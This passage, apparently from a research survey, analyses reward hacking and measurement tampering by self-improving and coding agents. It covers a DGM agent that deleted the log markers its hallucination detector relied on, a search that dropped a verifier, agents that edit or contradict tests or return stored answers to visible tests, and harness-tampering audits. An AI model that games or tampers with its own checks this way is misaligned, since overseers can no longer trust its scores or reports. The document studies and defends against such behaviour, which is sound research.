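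In their model, a firm doesn't know what harm it is causing and has to pay for an investigation before it can fix anything. Investigating creates documents and potential whistle-blowers, so the regulator becomes more likely to discover any harm the firm leaves unfixed. Suppose the regulator sets the fine so that a firm that has investigated expects to pay exactly the cost of the harm. That firm will make the right decision about what to fix, but too few firms will investigate. An investigation may uncover harm that is too expensive to fix, in which case the firm has only increased its risk of a fine. A firm that doesn't investigate also expects to pay less than the full cost of the harm, so it has less to gain from finding and fixing it.

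Pfaff and Sanchirico give an example in which the regulator catches 30% of the firms that have investigated and 15% of those that haven't. If the fine is 3.33 times the harm, firms that investigated expect to pay for the full harm, and firms that didn't expect to pay for half of it. Their benchmark solution is a higher fine for firms that did not investigate, here 6.67 times the harm. Both kinds of firm then expect to pay the same amount, so investigating is no longer penalised. The extra fine corresponds to m in the removal condition.

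The regulator could instead reduce the fines for anything a firm finds in its own audit, which corresponds to lowering c, but firms might then have less reason to prevent the harm. Guerrero and Innes found signs of both effects in data on American industries from 1989 to 2003. State laws that gave self-auditing firms limited protection tended to reduce toxic pollution, but sweeping immunity increased it. A pipeline search has a similar trade-off. With c at zero, the search can't reduce penalties by deleting the verifier, but it also gains nothing by improving the verifier unless the score rewards better finished work.

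A regulator usually can't observe how hard a firm has looked for problems, so Pfaff and Sanchirico propose indirect signs, such as whether the regulator found the violation through a revealing internal document. This is more likely if the firm has investigated. They assume such documents are involved in 70% of the cases against firms that investigated and 20% of the cases against firms that didn't. Fines of four-thirds of the harm with a document and eight times the harm without one then make both kinds of firm expect to pay exactly the cost of the harm. (The article prints the first fine as one-third of the harm, but its calculations only work with four-thirds.) Unlike the regulator, the evaluator in a pipeline search can check the design for a verifier, but it can't as easily tell whether the verifier does any useful checking.

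Other economists have studied offenders who can make themselves harder to catch. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, shows that the highest possible fine is then not necessarily the best, because avoidance has its own costs. Jensen, Kvaloy and colleagues (2013) model price-fixing cartels and find that a higher fine can lead them to overcharge more, but only where a leniency programme is in force. Langlais extends Malik's model and finds that tougher policies can lead to fewer arrests but more crime. The Berkeley group saw a similar result in the search that could change the team, where recorded failures fell but fewer programs worked.

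The comparison has limits, though. A firm decides against an audit because it foresees the fine, so announcing a fine can change its behaviour before anyone pays. OpenEvolve's selection rule has no foresight or intent, so m has no effect until the search has generated and scored a team without a verifier, and the verifier disappears only if that team scores well. The language model that proposes the edits could conceivably work out that deleting the verifier would raise the score, but the published accounts don't report any such reasoning.

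A firm that doesn't audit still has some chance of getting caught, 15% in the example. The Berkeley score, by contrast, included no separate test of the program, so a bug that only the reviewer would have found could easily leave the score unchanged. The penalties also differ, because the regulator fines Coors for its emissions, while the verification modes in MAST penalise faults in the checking. A regulator that worked like the Berkeley score would have fined Coors for a careless audit but not for skipping the audit altogether.

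## Self-modifying coding agents that removed what the score looked for

The Berkeley search redesigned the team but left the annotator and its transcripts alone. A coding agent that rewrites its own program can interfere with the evaluation more directly, because the code it edits may also write the logs that the evaluator reads. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the evaluator searched for certain markers in the agent's output. One version of the agent deleted the code that wrote the markers and got a perfect score without fixing the fault that the score penalised.

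### How the agent rewrites itself

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impractical for real software, so the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), built by Zhang and colleagues, tests each change on programming tasks instead. It starts from a simple agent with a fixed language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and editing files.

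In each iteration, DGM picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those that have scored well and produced few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code. The new agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code. An agent can edit its own Python code, including its prompts, tools and logging, but not the code that maintains the archive and picks parents.

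In the main experiments, the score was the share of tasks solved. Over 80 iterations, it rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real issues from open-source software projects. The markers come from a separate experiment, in which Zhang and colleagues replaced this score with a score for a particular fault.

### A score for invented tool use

When its context grew very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without calling the tool. In one log, it reported that six tests had passed in 0.001 seconds and explained why such a short time was expected, but it had not run any tests. According to *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a post by Sakana AI, one of the organisations behind the project, the invented log becomes part of the agent's context, so the agent later proceeds as if its changes had passed the tests.

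Zhang and colleagues detected these inventions as follows:

1. When the agent really calls a tool, its code adds special markers to the log entry.
2. When the model invents a call, it imitates the format of real entries, including the markers.
3. A detection function searches the model's plain text for markers. If it finds any, it reports an invented call.

Each task was worth up to two points. An agent earned one point if no invented tool use was detected, and could then earn a second if every call to the model used a tool. The final score was the average over three SWE-bench tasks. The group considered three tasks enough because a model that invents tool use on one task is likely to do so on others.

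This score, like the Berkeley one, mostly counts a fault and doesn't measure whether the agent solved the task. It also depends on the agent's own code to write the markers. If the detection function finds no markers in the model's text, the model may have stopped inventing calls, or it may have had no markers to imitate. To guard against the second possibility, Zhang and colleagues told the agent not to change the markers and hid the detection functions from it while it edited itself.

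### Nodes 96 and 114

The experiment ran for 150 iterations and produced two high-scoring agents. The first, node 96 in the archive, scored 1.67. Its ancestors had improved the logging of tool calls, to make invented calls easier to detect, and then tried several ways of dealing with them. One way was to delete an invented call from the model's output after confirming that the agent had not used the tool. Zhang and colleagues judge that node 96 solved the problem to some extent and did not hack the score.

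If each point is all or nothing, an average of 1.67 over three tasks means two points on two of them and one on the third. In that case, the detection function found nothing invented in any task, and node 96 lost only one point, because at least one call to the model didn't use a tool. Deleting invented text is an improvement, since the agent no longer reads false test results. But the model may be inventing calls as often as before, and the score doesn't show whether that tendency changed.

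Node 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage. The original code recorded each tool's name, input and result with separate markers. The new code put the same information into a single structured record without markers, under the comment "Use structured format instead of text markers". A reviewer who didn't know what the markers were for would probably have approved this as tidying up. The model could still invent tool calls, but the detection function now had no markers to find. Zhang and colleagues don't explain how node 114 earned the second point for each task, which was supposed to depend on real tool use.

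Node 114 had the best score in the run, so the score didn't reveal the problem. Sakana AI says the group caught it because the archive keeps a traceable record of every change, so people could read the edit. It also says DGM removed the markers "in some cases", which suggests node 114 wasn't the only one, but neither account gives a count.

Zhang and colleagues found that such hacking was more frequent when they did not hide the detection functions. They give no rates or number of runs, so the size of the effect is unknown. A search could produce an edit like node 114's by accident, if a harmless-looking tidy-up happened to score well, but such accidents should be about equally common whether or not the agent can read the detection functions. So if the difference is real, the language model was probably using information about the score to choose at least some of its edits. The published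 accounts of the Berkeley runs contain no comparable evidence.

Hiding the functions did not prevent the hack at node 114. The instruction not to change the markers may have been a clue, since it singled out one detail of the logging code as important.

### Gaming a specification and tampering with a measurement

Both searches raised their scores by removing something. In the Berkeley runs, the search removed a working part of the team, but the transcripts still accurately recorded what the remaining agents did. The agent at node 114 kept all its working parts but removed the evidence its score depended on.

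*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) provides a way to separate these cases by distinguishing the state of the world, the reward function's observation of that state, and the reward it calculates from the observation. An agent can obtain an undeserved reward by changing any one of them.

| Route to an undeserved reward | What changes | Example |
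|---|---|---|
| Gaming | The state, to one that the reward function overvalues | The Berkeley team without a verifier |
| Input tampering | The relationship between the state and the observation | Node 114 |
| Reward function tampering | The calculation of the reward | An agent that edits a scoring script to return full marks |

In one example of input tampering, an agent earns a reward for each diamond its camera shows in a goal area. The agent can tape small pictures of diamonds to the lens. The reward function still counts correctly, but the image no longer shows what is in the goal area.

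Published papers use these terms less consistently than the table does. Everitt and colleagues first define reward tampering to exclude gaming, but later describe input tampering as a type of gaming. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) and *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) both classify measurement tampering as a type of specification gaming, a term that means much the same as reward hacking. The table uses "gaming" more narrowly, to mean exploiting a flaw in the score without interfering with the measurement.

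Roger and colleagues wrote a set of short programs that illustrate tampering. Each program starts with a diamond in a vault and ends with three checks that it is still there. In some programs, one piece of code removes the diamond and another changes the vault's printed description so that it still mentions one. Roger and colleagues call the result a "fake positive" when all three checks pass but the diamond is gone. Node 114's perfect score is the same kind of false success.

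*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures* associates measurement tampering especially with systems that act in the physical world, and it associates direct changes to the reward function with software such as coding assistants. Node 114 doesn't fit that pattern because it is a coding agent that interfered with data collection and left the scoring function alone.

The Berkeley case isn't purely gaming either. Everitt and colleagues allow the relationship between the state and the observation to vary within the range the designer intended, and count changes beyond that range as tampering. A robot may turn its head, for example, even though this changes what its camera shows. If the Berkeley transcripts were only meant to show how well the agents worked together, removing the reviewer was gaming. But a reviewer's complaints are evidence about the program, so if the transcripts were meant to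 show whether the program worked, removing the reviewer also broke part of the measurement.

### Whether the distinction affects the remedy

To prevent tampering, a designer has to put the measurement out of the agent's reach. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested this with agents that build machine-learning models and report a test score. The agents tried to change how the score was calculated or reported in about half of ordinary runs. Locking the evaluator eliminated these attempts but increased the median running time by 25–31%. The paper also studied a second route, access to the test data during training, and each defence blocked only one of the two. The evidence covers only three tasks and two language models.

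A locked evaluator would not have stopped the Berkeley search, which never altered the annotator. It might not have stopped node 114 either, because Zhang and colleagues had already hidden the detection functions, and the weak point was the logging code those functions relied on for evidence.

*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap in a theorem-proving task. The verifier ran in isolation and rebuilt the agent's project from scratch, but the agent had added a setting to its files that switched off the check the proof's validity depended on. The verifier used that setting in the rebuild and awarded full marks. As in the DGM case, part of the measurement was in code the agent could edit.

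Zheng and colleagues also examined what six standard isolation methods could prevent. Running the verifier in a separate environment removed most of the exposure in four of their seven categories. None of the six helped when the criterion for success was inadequate, or when a failed check counted as a pass.

*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) concludes that a self-editing agent must never control its own grading or audit logs. That rule would have prevented the edit at node 114 if it covered the logging code, but the Berkeley search could have removed the verifier without breaking the rule. Preventing that removal requires a different score or tighter limits on what the search can edit.

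Everitt and colleagues find a similar limit in their theoretical work. One of their solutions to input tampering bases the reward on the full history of actions and observations. For DGM, the score could then take account of the edit that deleted the markers. But the agent could still game the score if the reward function could not determine from that history whether the agent had done the task.

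The distinction matters less for detection. Running the finished program would show that the Berkeley team's code was worse, and a separate record of the commands the computer executed would reveal node 114's invented tool calls. Both checks use evidence that the search cannot change and that is directly relevant to the intended result.

### An audit of five systems

Node 114 is a single case that its developers chose to publish. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) looked for other cases in the published runs of five systems. The harness is the code that runs a language model, gives it tools, and records and scores its work. Wang and colleagues use "harness tampering" for edits that compromise this code, such as a two-line change that replaces a calculated accuracy with 1.0 before saving it.

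Each case is classified by functional role and by obligation. The functional role is where the problem occurs: in running an agent (execution), measuring its results (evaluation), choosing which agents to keep (selection), storing results (recording) or passing material to later iterations (propagation). The obligation is the condition the edit violates.

| Obligation | Condition that must hold |
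|---|---|
| Measurement validity | A measurement supports the conclusion stated about its target |
| Representational fidelity | A record matches the event or value it represents |
| Procedural integrity | An edit follows the procedure that governs a calculation or decision |
| Authorisation and access | Actions stay within their permitted boundaries |
| Protected artefacts | Protected objects keep their required contents and identity |
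| Provenance | Each item has the correct source, run and version |
| Completeness | Every required member is present at the point of judgement or handoff |

Replacing the accuracy with 1.0 is a recording problem that violates representational fidelity. Node 114's edit would also be a recording problem, and it arguably violates the rule on protected artefacts, because the agent was told to leave the markers alone. Removing the Berkeley verifier fits best under completeness.

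Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, give a reason for sorting edits this way. Changing the information an agent retrieves affects what the model has to work with, but changing a verification rule affects how its work is judged. Developers hide that difference if they describe every edit as self-improvement.

Real edits aren't labelled for tampering, so Wang and colleagues first tested their auditors on edits they had planted. They took recorded changes from AFlow, DGM and HyperAgents, and had GPT 5.6 Sol add one to five pairs of edits to each. Both edits in a pair were in the same place and appeared to have the same purpose, but only one violated an obligation. The auditor had to find the tampering among all the other changes. It could not score well just by recognising Sol's coding style, because Sol had written both edits in each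 pair.

| Auditor | Planted tampering found | Harmless planted edits flagged | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 86.7% | 9.3% | $244.00 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.2% | 9.4% | $168.90 |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 74.9% | 6.3% | $7.90 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 24.8% | 0.2% | $14.70 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained for the task | 83.4% | 81.2% | $3.50 |

Wang and colleagues chose Luna for the real audit because it was cheap and reasonably accurate. They applied it to each iteration of the main runs from ADAS, AFlow, DGM, HyperAgents and ScientistOne. HyperAgents evolves both the agents that do the tasks and the code that improves them. ScientistOne is an automated research system whose agents can change their workspaces and shared settings, though it doesn't rewrite its own harness.

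| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration | Total findings | Findings in the final best agent's ancestry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | 145 | Unknown |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 21 | 0.3 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 | 166 | 3.5 |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 425 | 5.2 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 17 | 1.0 |

The totals imply that Luna examined about 890 iterations, roughly half of them from HyperAgents.

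### How far to trust the rates

These rates come from one language model's findings, and its errors could change them a lot. Luna flagged 6.3% of the harmless planted edits, but the audit counts an iteration if it contains even one finding, and an iteration can include many edits. If Luna had a 6.3% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless edit, independently of the others, an iteration with ten such edits would have a 48% chance of at least one false finding. With fifteen harmless edits, the chance would be 62%, close to DGM's rate of 63.1%.

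That calculation probably overstates the problem, because Wang and colleagues designed the harmless edits to resemble tampering, and Luna should more easily clear an ordinary change to a file viewer. Luna also missed a quarter of the planted tampering, so the totals probably omit some real cases. Readers can't correct for either error without knowing how many plausible targets each iteration contained. The number of targets may explain some of the differences between the systems, since a system that makes larger edits gives Luna more to flag.

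The planted test covered AFlow, DGM and HyperAgents, but not ScientistOne or ADAS, which has the highest rate. Wang and colleagues inspected a sample of Luna's predictions by hand, but the main text of their paper doesn't report how many real findings held up. That figure would be more informative about the audit than any result from planted edits. A second audit with Gemini 3.7 Flash would also help. Gemini would miss most of the tampering, but it flagged so few harmless edits that any finding it shared with Luna would be much more credible.

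Even a correct finding of harness tampering doesn't mean that an agent raised its score dishonestly. Wang and colleagues describe harness tampering as a rise in measured performance without a matching gain in ability, but they classify edits without considering the model's intent or whether the edit benefited the agent. For example, an edit that stores a result under the wrong version number could count as a provenance violation without affecting the score.

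This may explain much of the contrast with Zhang and colleagues' own review of DGM, in which they found "no evidence of harmful or malicious behavior" and said the edits mainly improved coding ability. The best agent from the SWE-bench run also solved 28.9% of tasks on Polyglot, a separate programming benchmark, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent. A run can therefore have a high rate of findings and still make real progress. The 166 DGM findings probably don't include node 114, because the audit covered only the main runs.

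Shah and Kathrotia cite the audit as showing that self-improving agents "frequently weaken unit-test assertions", hide error codes or edit scoring scripts when they have access to them. The audit's main text doesn't give rates for any of these actions, so its figures can't support such a specific claim.

### What persisted, and what was missing

To see whether tampering survived selection, Wang and colleagues traced the ancestry of the best agent at each iteration and counted the findings still active in its code. By the end, the best HyperAgents averaged 5.2 active findings and the best DGM agents 3.5. Some of these dated from the first ten iterations and had survived runs of 80 to 100 iterations. AFlow's runs lasted no more than 20 iterations, and some of its final agents had no findings. The ADAS data were not detailed enough to reconstruct an ancestry.

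Gertler and colleagues explain why such persistence could be dangerous. An agent might first change a test to accept incomplete work, then give a new tool permission to write files, and later switch off the approval step for that tool. Each edit could look minor on its own, but together they would weaken verification and let the agent do more. The example is hypothetical, and the audit doesn't show whether the findings in any ancestry combined this way.

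The counts don't show that selection favoured tampering either. A longer ancestry contains more edits, so it will accumulate more findings, including false ones, even if they have no effect on selection. The average DGM iteration had 1.18 findings, so 3.5 is about what three average iterations would produce. To test whether selection favoured tampering, Wang and colleagues would have to compare the best agents with less successful ones whose ancestries are equally long.

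Removed verifiers would fall under completeness, which accounts for 22% of the DGM findings, or about 37. This category covers any missing member of a required set, so it would also include deleted tests and omitted results. The labels are also unreliable, because Luna assigned the correct obligation to 46.0% of the planted tampering, which is about 61% of the cases it found. Some of the 37 may therefore belong in other categories, and some removed checks may be listed under procedural integrity. The main text describes no case in which an agent deleted its verifier.

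Zhang and colleagues report that in DGM's main runs, where the score was the share of tasks solved, the agents added checks rather than removing them. These included a step to validate the agents' changes and another in which a language model compared several attempts and chose the best.

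## What held-out tests show about reward and real success

DGM's agents improved on the tasks that the search used to select them and on Polyglot, a separate benchmark. Without the Polyglot result, it would have been hard to tell how much of the improvement was real. Tests that a search never uses are called held-out tests, and they are the usual way to check whether a higher score means better work.

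### How to measure the gap

The gap can be written as a formula. If S is the score and T is the success rate in downstream evaluation, with 0 for the old design and 1 for the new one, then

gap = (S₁ − S₀) − (T₁ − T₀)

Suppose a search scores a pipeline by the percentage of runs in which the annotator finds no failures. The search deletes the verifier, and the score rises from 40% to 70%, but the success rate on held-out tasks falls from 50% to 45%. The two changes differ by 35 percentage points.

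The gap can be positive even when the work has improved. If success had risen from 50% to 60%, the gap would still be 20 points, but the new pipeline would be better. Reports of a gap should therefore include the change in T.

Both quantities also have to be on the same scale. The Berkeley score, 1/(1 + n), isn't a percentage, so subtracting a change in success rate from a change in that score gives a meaningless number. For the Berkeley runs, we can only compare the directions of the two changes.

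A fair measurement uses tests that the search hasn't seen and that its designs can't interfere with. The second condition can be hard to meet. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, a benchmark of long programming projects with mostly hidden tests, describe successful attacks on early versions of their own graders. In one, a program reused stored outputs to make an encryption function look 194 times faster, while the reference solution made it 38 times faster. The graders now change the inputs on every timed call.

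Researchers should also test the old and new designs on the same tasks, because a few easy tasks can hide a real loss. They can then compare the designs task by task, which removes much of the noise.

Repeated runs matter because agents are inconsistent. Zeng and colleagues ran each model four times on each of their 69 tasks. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded in 18.5% of runs but solved 31.9% of the tasks at least once, so it succeeded in only a little over half of its attempts at the tasks it could solve. A researcher would need about 350 independent runs of each design to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall in success from 40% to 30% at the usual 5% significance level. Repeating the search would show how often it removes the verifier, not how well one particular team works.

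Finally, the measurement needs a comparison design that kept its verifier and is otherwise as similar as possible. If the two designs differ in several ways, any of the differences could explain the result.

The published Berkeley account of the removal, in which success fell from 40% to 30%, meets only some of these conditions. It includes a comparison team with a verifier, apparently tested on the same benchmark. But the search may have seen some of the test tasks, the account has no repeated runs for the team without a verifier, and the two teams differ in more than the verifier. A cleaner test would run the two-coder team with and without the reviewer.

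### GenProg and Kali

Researchers working on automated program repair ran into a similar problem a decade earlier. GenProg, the best-known repair tool of that period, takes a faulty C program and a set of tests, at least one of which fails because of the bug. It deletes statements or inserts copies of statements from elsewhere in the program, favours versions that pass more tests, and stops when one version passes them all. Its developers reported in 2012 that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in real software.

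In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), Qi, Long and colleagues re-examined the patches behind that claim and those from two related tools, RSRepair and AE. They checked whether each patch gave the right output on the tests, and then whether it fixed the fault.

| Tool | Patches examined | Passed the tests | Of these, equivalent to a single deletion | Correct |
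|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 104 | 5 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 37 | 4 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 22 | 3 |

GenProg's five correct patches covered only two of the 105 bugs.

The other 304 GenProg patches gave a wrong output on at least one test, but GenProg had accepted them because the test scripts were faulty. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 scripts checked only that the program exited without signalling an error. For the programming language PHP, the patched version ran its own test script, so a patch could crash the script and still be accepted. As at node 114, part of the measurement depended on code the search could change.

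Most of the patches that did pass amounted to deleting a line or block of code, or to making the function or program exit early. Qi and colleagues found that the only test of a feature was often the one that exposed its bug, so removing the feature made that failure disappear without causing any other test to fail.

Several patches removed a safety check, which makes them the closest parallel to the Berkeley case. One version of libtiff had a faulty check for integer overflow, which happens when a number is too large for the space reserved for it. In one test, the check rejected valid input, but no test contained input that it should have blocked. The repair tools deleted the check, which brought back a security hole that let a remote attacker run their own code. The tests counted the check's mistakes but not the attacks it blocked, and the Berkeley score treated the verifier in much the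 same way.

To see how well deletion alone would work, Qi and colleagues built Kali, which can only remove functionality. Kali can delete a statement, insert an early return, or force a condition so that the program always takes the same branch. It found patches that passed the tests for 27 of the 105 bugs and correct patches for three. GenProg could make more complex edits, but it found patches that passed the tests for only 18 bugs and correct patches for two. Deletion is sometimes the right repair. For two of Kali's three correct patches, the human developers had also deleted an "if" statement.

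Better tests stopped GenProg from producing wrong patches, but they didn't help it find correct ones. Qi and colleagues repaired the scripts, added tests that exposed the earlier bad patches, and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches for two of the bugs, all wrong. After they added tests for those, it produced none. This may be because GenProg's edits could rarely express a correct repair. A pipeline search could have the same limitation, since preventing it from removing the verifier helps only if it can also write a better one.

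Two members of the group had developed a rival repair tool, so they had some interest in the outcome. But for each incorrect GenProg and AE patch that had passed, the group wrote and published a test that exposed the fault, so others can check their judgements. A more serious limitation is that 36 of the 105 "bugs" were deliberate changes to the software, not faults.

### Later repair studies with independent tests

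In the same year, *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, by Smith, Barr and colleagues, tested GenProg on faulty programs from an introductory programming course. Each of the six assignments had two independently written sets of tests. GenProg used one set to make its patch, and the researchers graded the result with the other. They ran GenProg 20 times on each combination of program and test coverage, with different random seeds.

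The median GenProg patch passed every test used to make it but only 75.0% of the held-out tests. When a program already passed most of its tests, GenProg was about as likely to break held-out tests as to fix them. More complete tests during the search led to better patches. The students who wrote the programs also overfitted when they repaired them, and GenProg did no worse. The assignments needed only 13 to 24 lines of code, though, so the percentages may not apply to large software.

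These tools are no longer used, because they rearranged existing code without any model of what it was for. Language models write much better patches, but some still pass the available tests and fail held-out ones. Ahmed and Shinnar (2025), in *Is the Cure Still Worse Than the Disease?*, measured this on 449 real software issues. One system wrote patches and another wrote tests from the bug reports, both using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Of the 229 patches that passed these tests, 50 (21.8%) failed the hidden tests. With GPT-4o, 33.0% of the patches that passed failed the hidden tests.

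They then let the model revise the patches that had failed, and 22 more passed the visible tests. Some of the new patches were wrong, one replaced a patch that was already correct, and two others replaced correct patches with incorrect ones, so the real gain was only four issues. In the formula's terms, the score rose by 4.9 percentage points and success by 0.9, a gap of 4.0 points.

Some of the 21.8% probably reflects bad tests rather than overfitting, because the system that wrote the tests produces a valid one for only about 63% of issues. When Ahmed and Shinnar revealed the real tests for the bug and hid only the tests of existing behaviour, the failure rate fell to 5.8%. That is an easier standard, but the fall suggests that the quality of the visible tests matters a great deal.

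The model could also change the test instead of the code. Of the 22 successful revisions with Claude, 18 changed only the code, three changed only the test, and one changed both.

### SpecBench

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between reward and real success for coding agents that build whole programs. Its 30 tasks range from a file parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent gets a written specification and a set of visible tests, most of which check one feature at a time. The held-out tests combine the same features as a user would. For a database, the visible tests cover joining, grouping and filtering separately, while a held-out test might require all three in one query.

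Zhao and colleagues subtract the held-out pass rate from the visible pass rate at the end of a run, whereas the formula above compares improvements. The two methods should give similar results because the agents start from empty stubs, which presumably pass few tests of either kind.

The experiment covered about 2,000 runs. The agents were Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source OpenCode with several other models, including versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen. Each worked inside an outer search that used the visible tests to choose which version of the program to develop next.

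Visible pass rates were close to 100% in most settings, but held-out pass rates varied widely. Claude Code's gap between the two was about 43–48 percentage points under all three search methods. Stronger models had smaller gaps on average, though none had a gap of zero. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst cases became more severe.

Larger programs also had larger gaps. The worst gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000. According to the body of the paper, the 90th-percentile gap, which reflects the runs with the largest gaps, grew by 27 points for every tenfold increase in code. The abstract gives 28. The relationship is loose (R² = 0.21), so program length is only a rough guide to the risk.

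In one run, Codex wrote a real C compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. It later produced a program that recognised the visible tests and returned stored answers. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones, and the search selected it over the compiler. The visible score rose by 44 points and held-out success fell by 43, so the gap between them widened by 87 points. As in the Berkeley runs, the search favoured a design that had lost the ability the score was supposed to measure.

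Most of the gaps in SpecBench came from features that worked separately but not together. Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs and found this problem much more often than deliberate exploits, which were rare. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its grouping code couldn't use columns created by its joining code. The paper calls any positive gap reward hacking, but a programmer honestly trying to meet the specification could easily make this mistake. Combining features is also harder than building each one separately, so some gap would probably appear even without pressure from the visible tests.

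A compiler built outside the search supports this reading. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it under human supervision, using a different set of tests. On SpecBench, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Optimising against SpecBench's visible tests can't explain that gap. The compiler handled valid programs well but accepted many invalid ones, because its original tests had contained only valid programs. Agents that did optimise against the visible tests had a median gap of 55 points on the same task. The search may account for much of the difference, but the supervised compiler also had far more development behind it.

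When the agents could also see tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but rose by 25 points on the C compiler.

An earlier version of the study, included as an appendix, had agents speed up small programs for graphics processors. In 73.8% of cases, the program ran faster on its own but didn't speed up the training of a full model. The gap between apparent and real success rates grew from 26.4 points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. These figures probably include many honest failures, because making one small component faster may have no noticeable effect on a large system.

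### An exact measure of true quality

Held-out tests are only a sample of what a user might need. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) avoided this limitation in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* by choosing a task in which they could calculate the true quality of every answer. A small language model had to explain why an access-control policy allowed or blocked a request. There were only 124,416 possible situations, so a program could work out exactly which facts determined each decision.

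The researchers trained the model with several flawed scores. One checked whether the cited facts were enough to justify the decision but did not penalise irrelevant ones. The model learned to cite nearly everything. Its training score reached 0.940, while its true quality on 96 held-out cases fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

Models trained on the flawed score ended 0.064 below their starting point and 0.204 below models trained on the exact score for the same number of steps, which improved to 0.871 on average. Comparing a new design only with its starting point can therefore miss most of the harm, because it leaves out the progress that a better score would have produced.

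The size of the loss varied a lot between setups. Arunkumar and colleagues found some loss in all ten replication runs, and in seven it was larger than two standard errors. The score failed because it overvalued answers padded with irrelevant facts. No check was removed in these experiments, so they support the general point about flawed scores but aren't evidence about deleting verifiers specifically.

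### When the agent can edit the tests

In SpecBench, an agent may write code to suit the visible tests. An agent with permission to edit the tests can also change or delete them. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often agents cheat by making the tests contradict the written instructions. For example, a test might demand the answer 3 when the specification clearly implies 2. The agents were told to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop if they found a contradiction. An agent that did so would fail the tests, so any pass meant that it had broken the rules. Because true success is zero by design, the pass rate equals the gap between reward and real success.

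GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tasks based on SWE-bench when one expected value was wrong, and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On shorter, self-contained problems, it passed only 2.9% of the tasks with one wrong value. Claude Opus 4.1 passed about half of the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 also wrote several kinds of special code to pass without editing the tests.

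The agents' working conditions had a large effect on pass rates. Allowing repeated submissions with feedback raised the average success rate on the ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, and the pass rate on the contradictory ones from 33% to 38%. Making the tests read-only helped most with models that usually edited them, but agents could still use other methods to pass. Hiding the tests reduced passes on the contradictory tasks to almost zero, but it also worsened performance on ordinary tasks. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end a task by asking for human help, GPT-5's pass rate on the contradictory tasks fell from 54% to 9%, but the option helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

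These percentages don't show how often agents tamper with tests in normal work, because honest agents can't pass an impossible task. The models also all date from 2025 or earlier. *TensorBench* (2026) gives some idea of the rate on tasks that agents can solve. In it, agents add features to a software framework and write some of the tests for their own code, so they could weaken or delete tests to pass. Language-model judges flagged at most 1.5% of runs for five of the seven agents. The rates were higher for Gemini 3.1 (5.4%) and Qwen3 (17.0%), mainly because these agents added tests that checked nothing useful.

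The low rates are encouraging, but *TensorBench* has no independent hidden tests, so we can't tell how many of the passing programs work. An agent may write a test in good faith that repeats the misunderstanding in its code. Zeng and colleagues saw something similar in their long projects, where failing agents often stopped early and reported success after checking their work only against their own expectations.

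### A loss that coding tests would miss

Held-out tests reveal a loss only in the abilities they measure. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) report that agents can become less safe as they improve themselves, whether the improvement changes the model, the memory, the tools or the workflow. One of their experiments used AFlow, the tree search over agent workflows, which improves a workflow using feedback from running it.

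The likely cause differs from the one in the Berkeley runs, where deleting the verifier could raise the score directly. A coding score doesn't measure refusals, so an agent may refuse fewer harmful requests as a side effect of changes that make it better at coding. The gap on held-out programming tasks could then be zero, and only a separate test with harmful requests would reveal the loss.

Shao and colleagues measured a decline of this kind in an agent that changed only its memory. A coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder spent three rounds on SWE-bench tasks and summarised the strategies that had worked. With these notes in its prompt, its refusal rate for requests to write harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the success rate of those requests rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The agent had no notes in the first measurement, so the longer prompt may have contributed to the fall. A comparison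 with unrelated notes of the same length would show how much of the fall came from the strategies.

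## When removing a verifier is a sound simplification

A search that deletes a verifier may have improved the pipeline. Some verifiers contribute too little to justify running them, and a human designer who noticed this would remove them too. The Berkeley penalty score can rise whether the deletion is useful or harmful, so a designer needs other evidence to tell which it was.

### What verification costs

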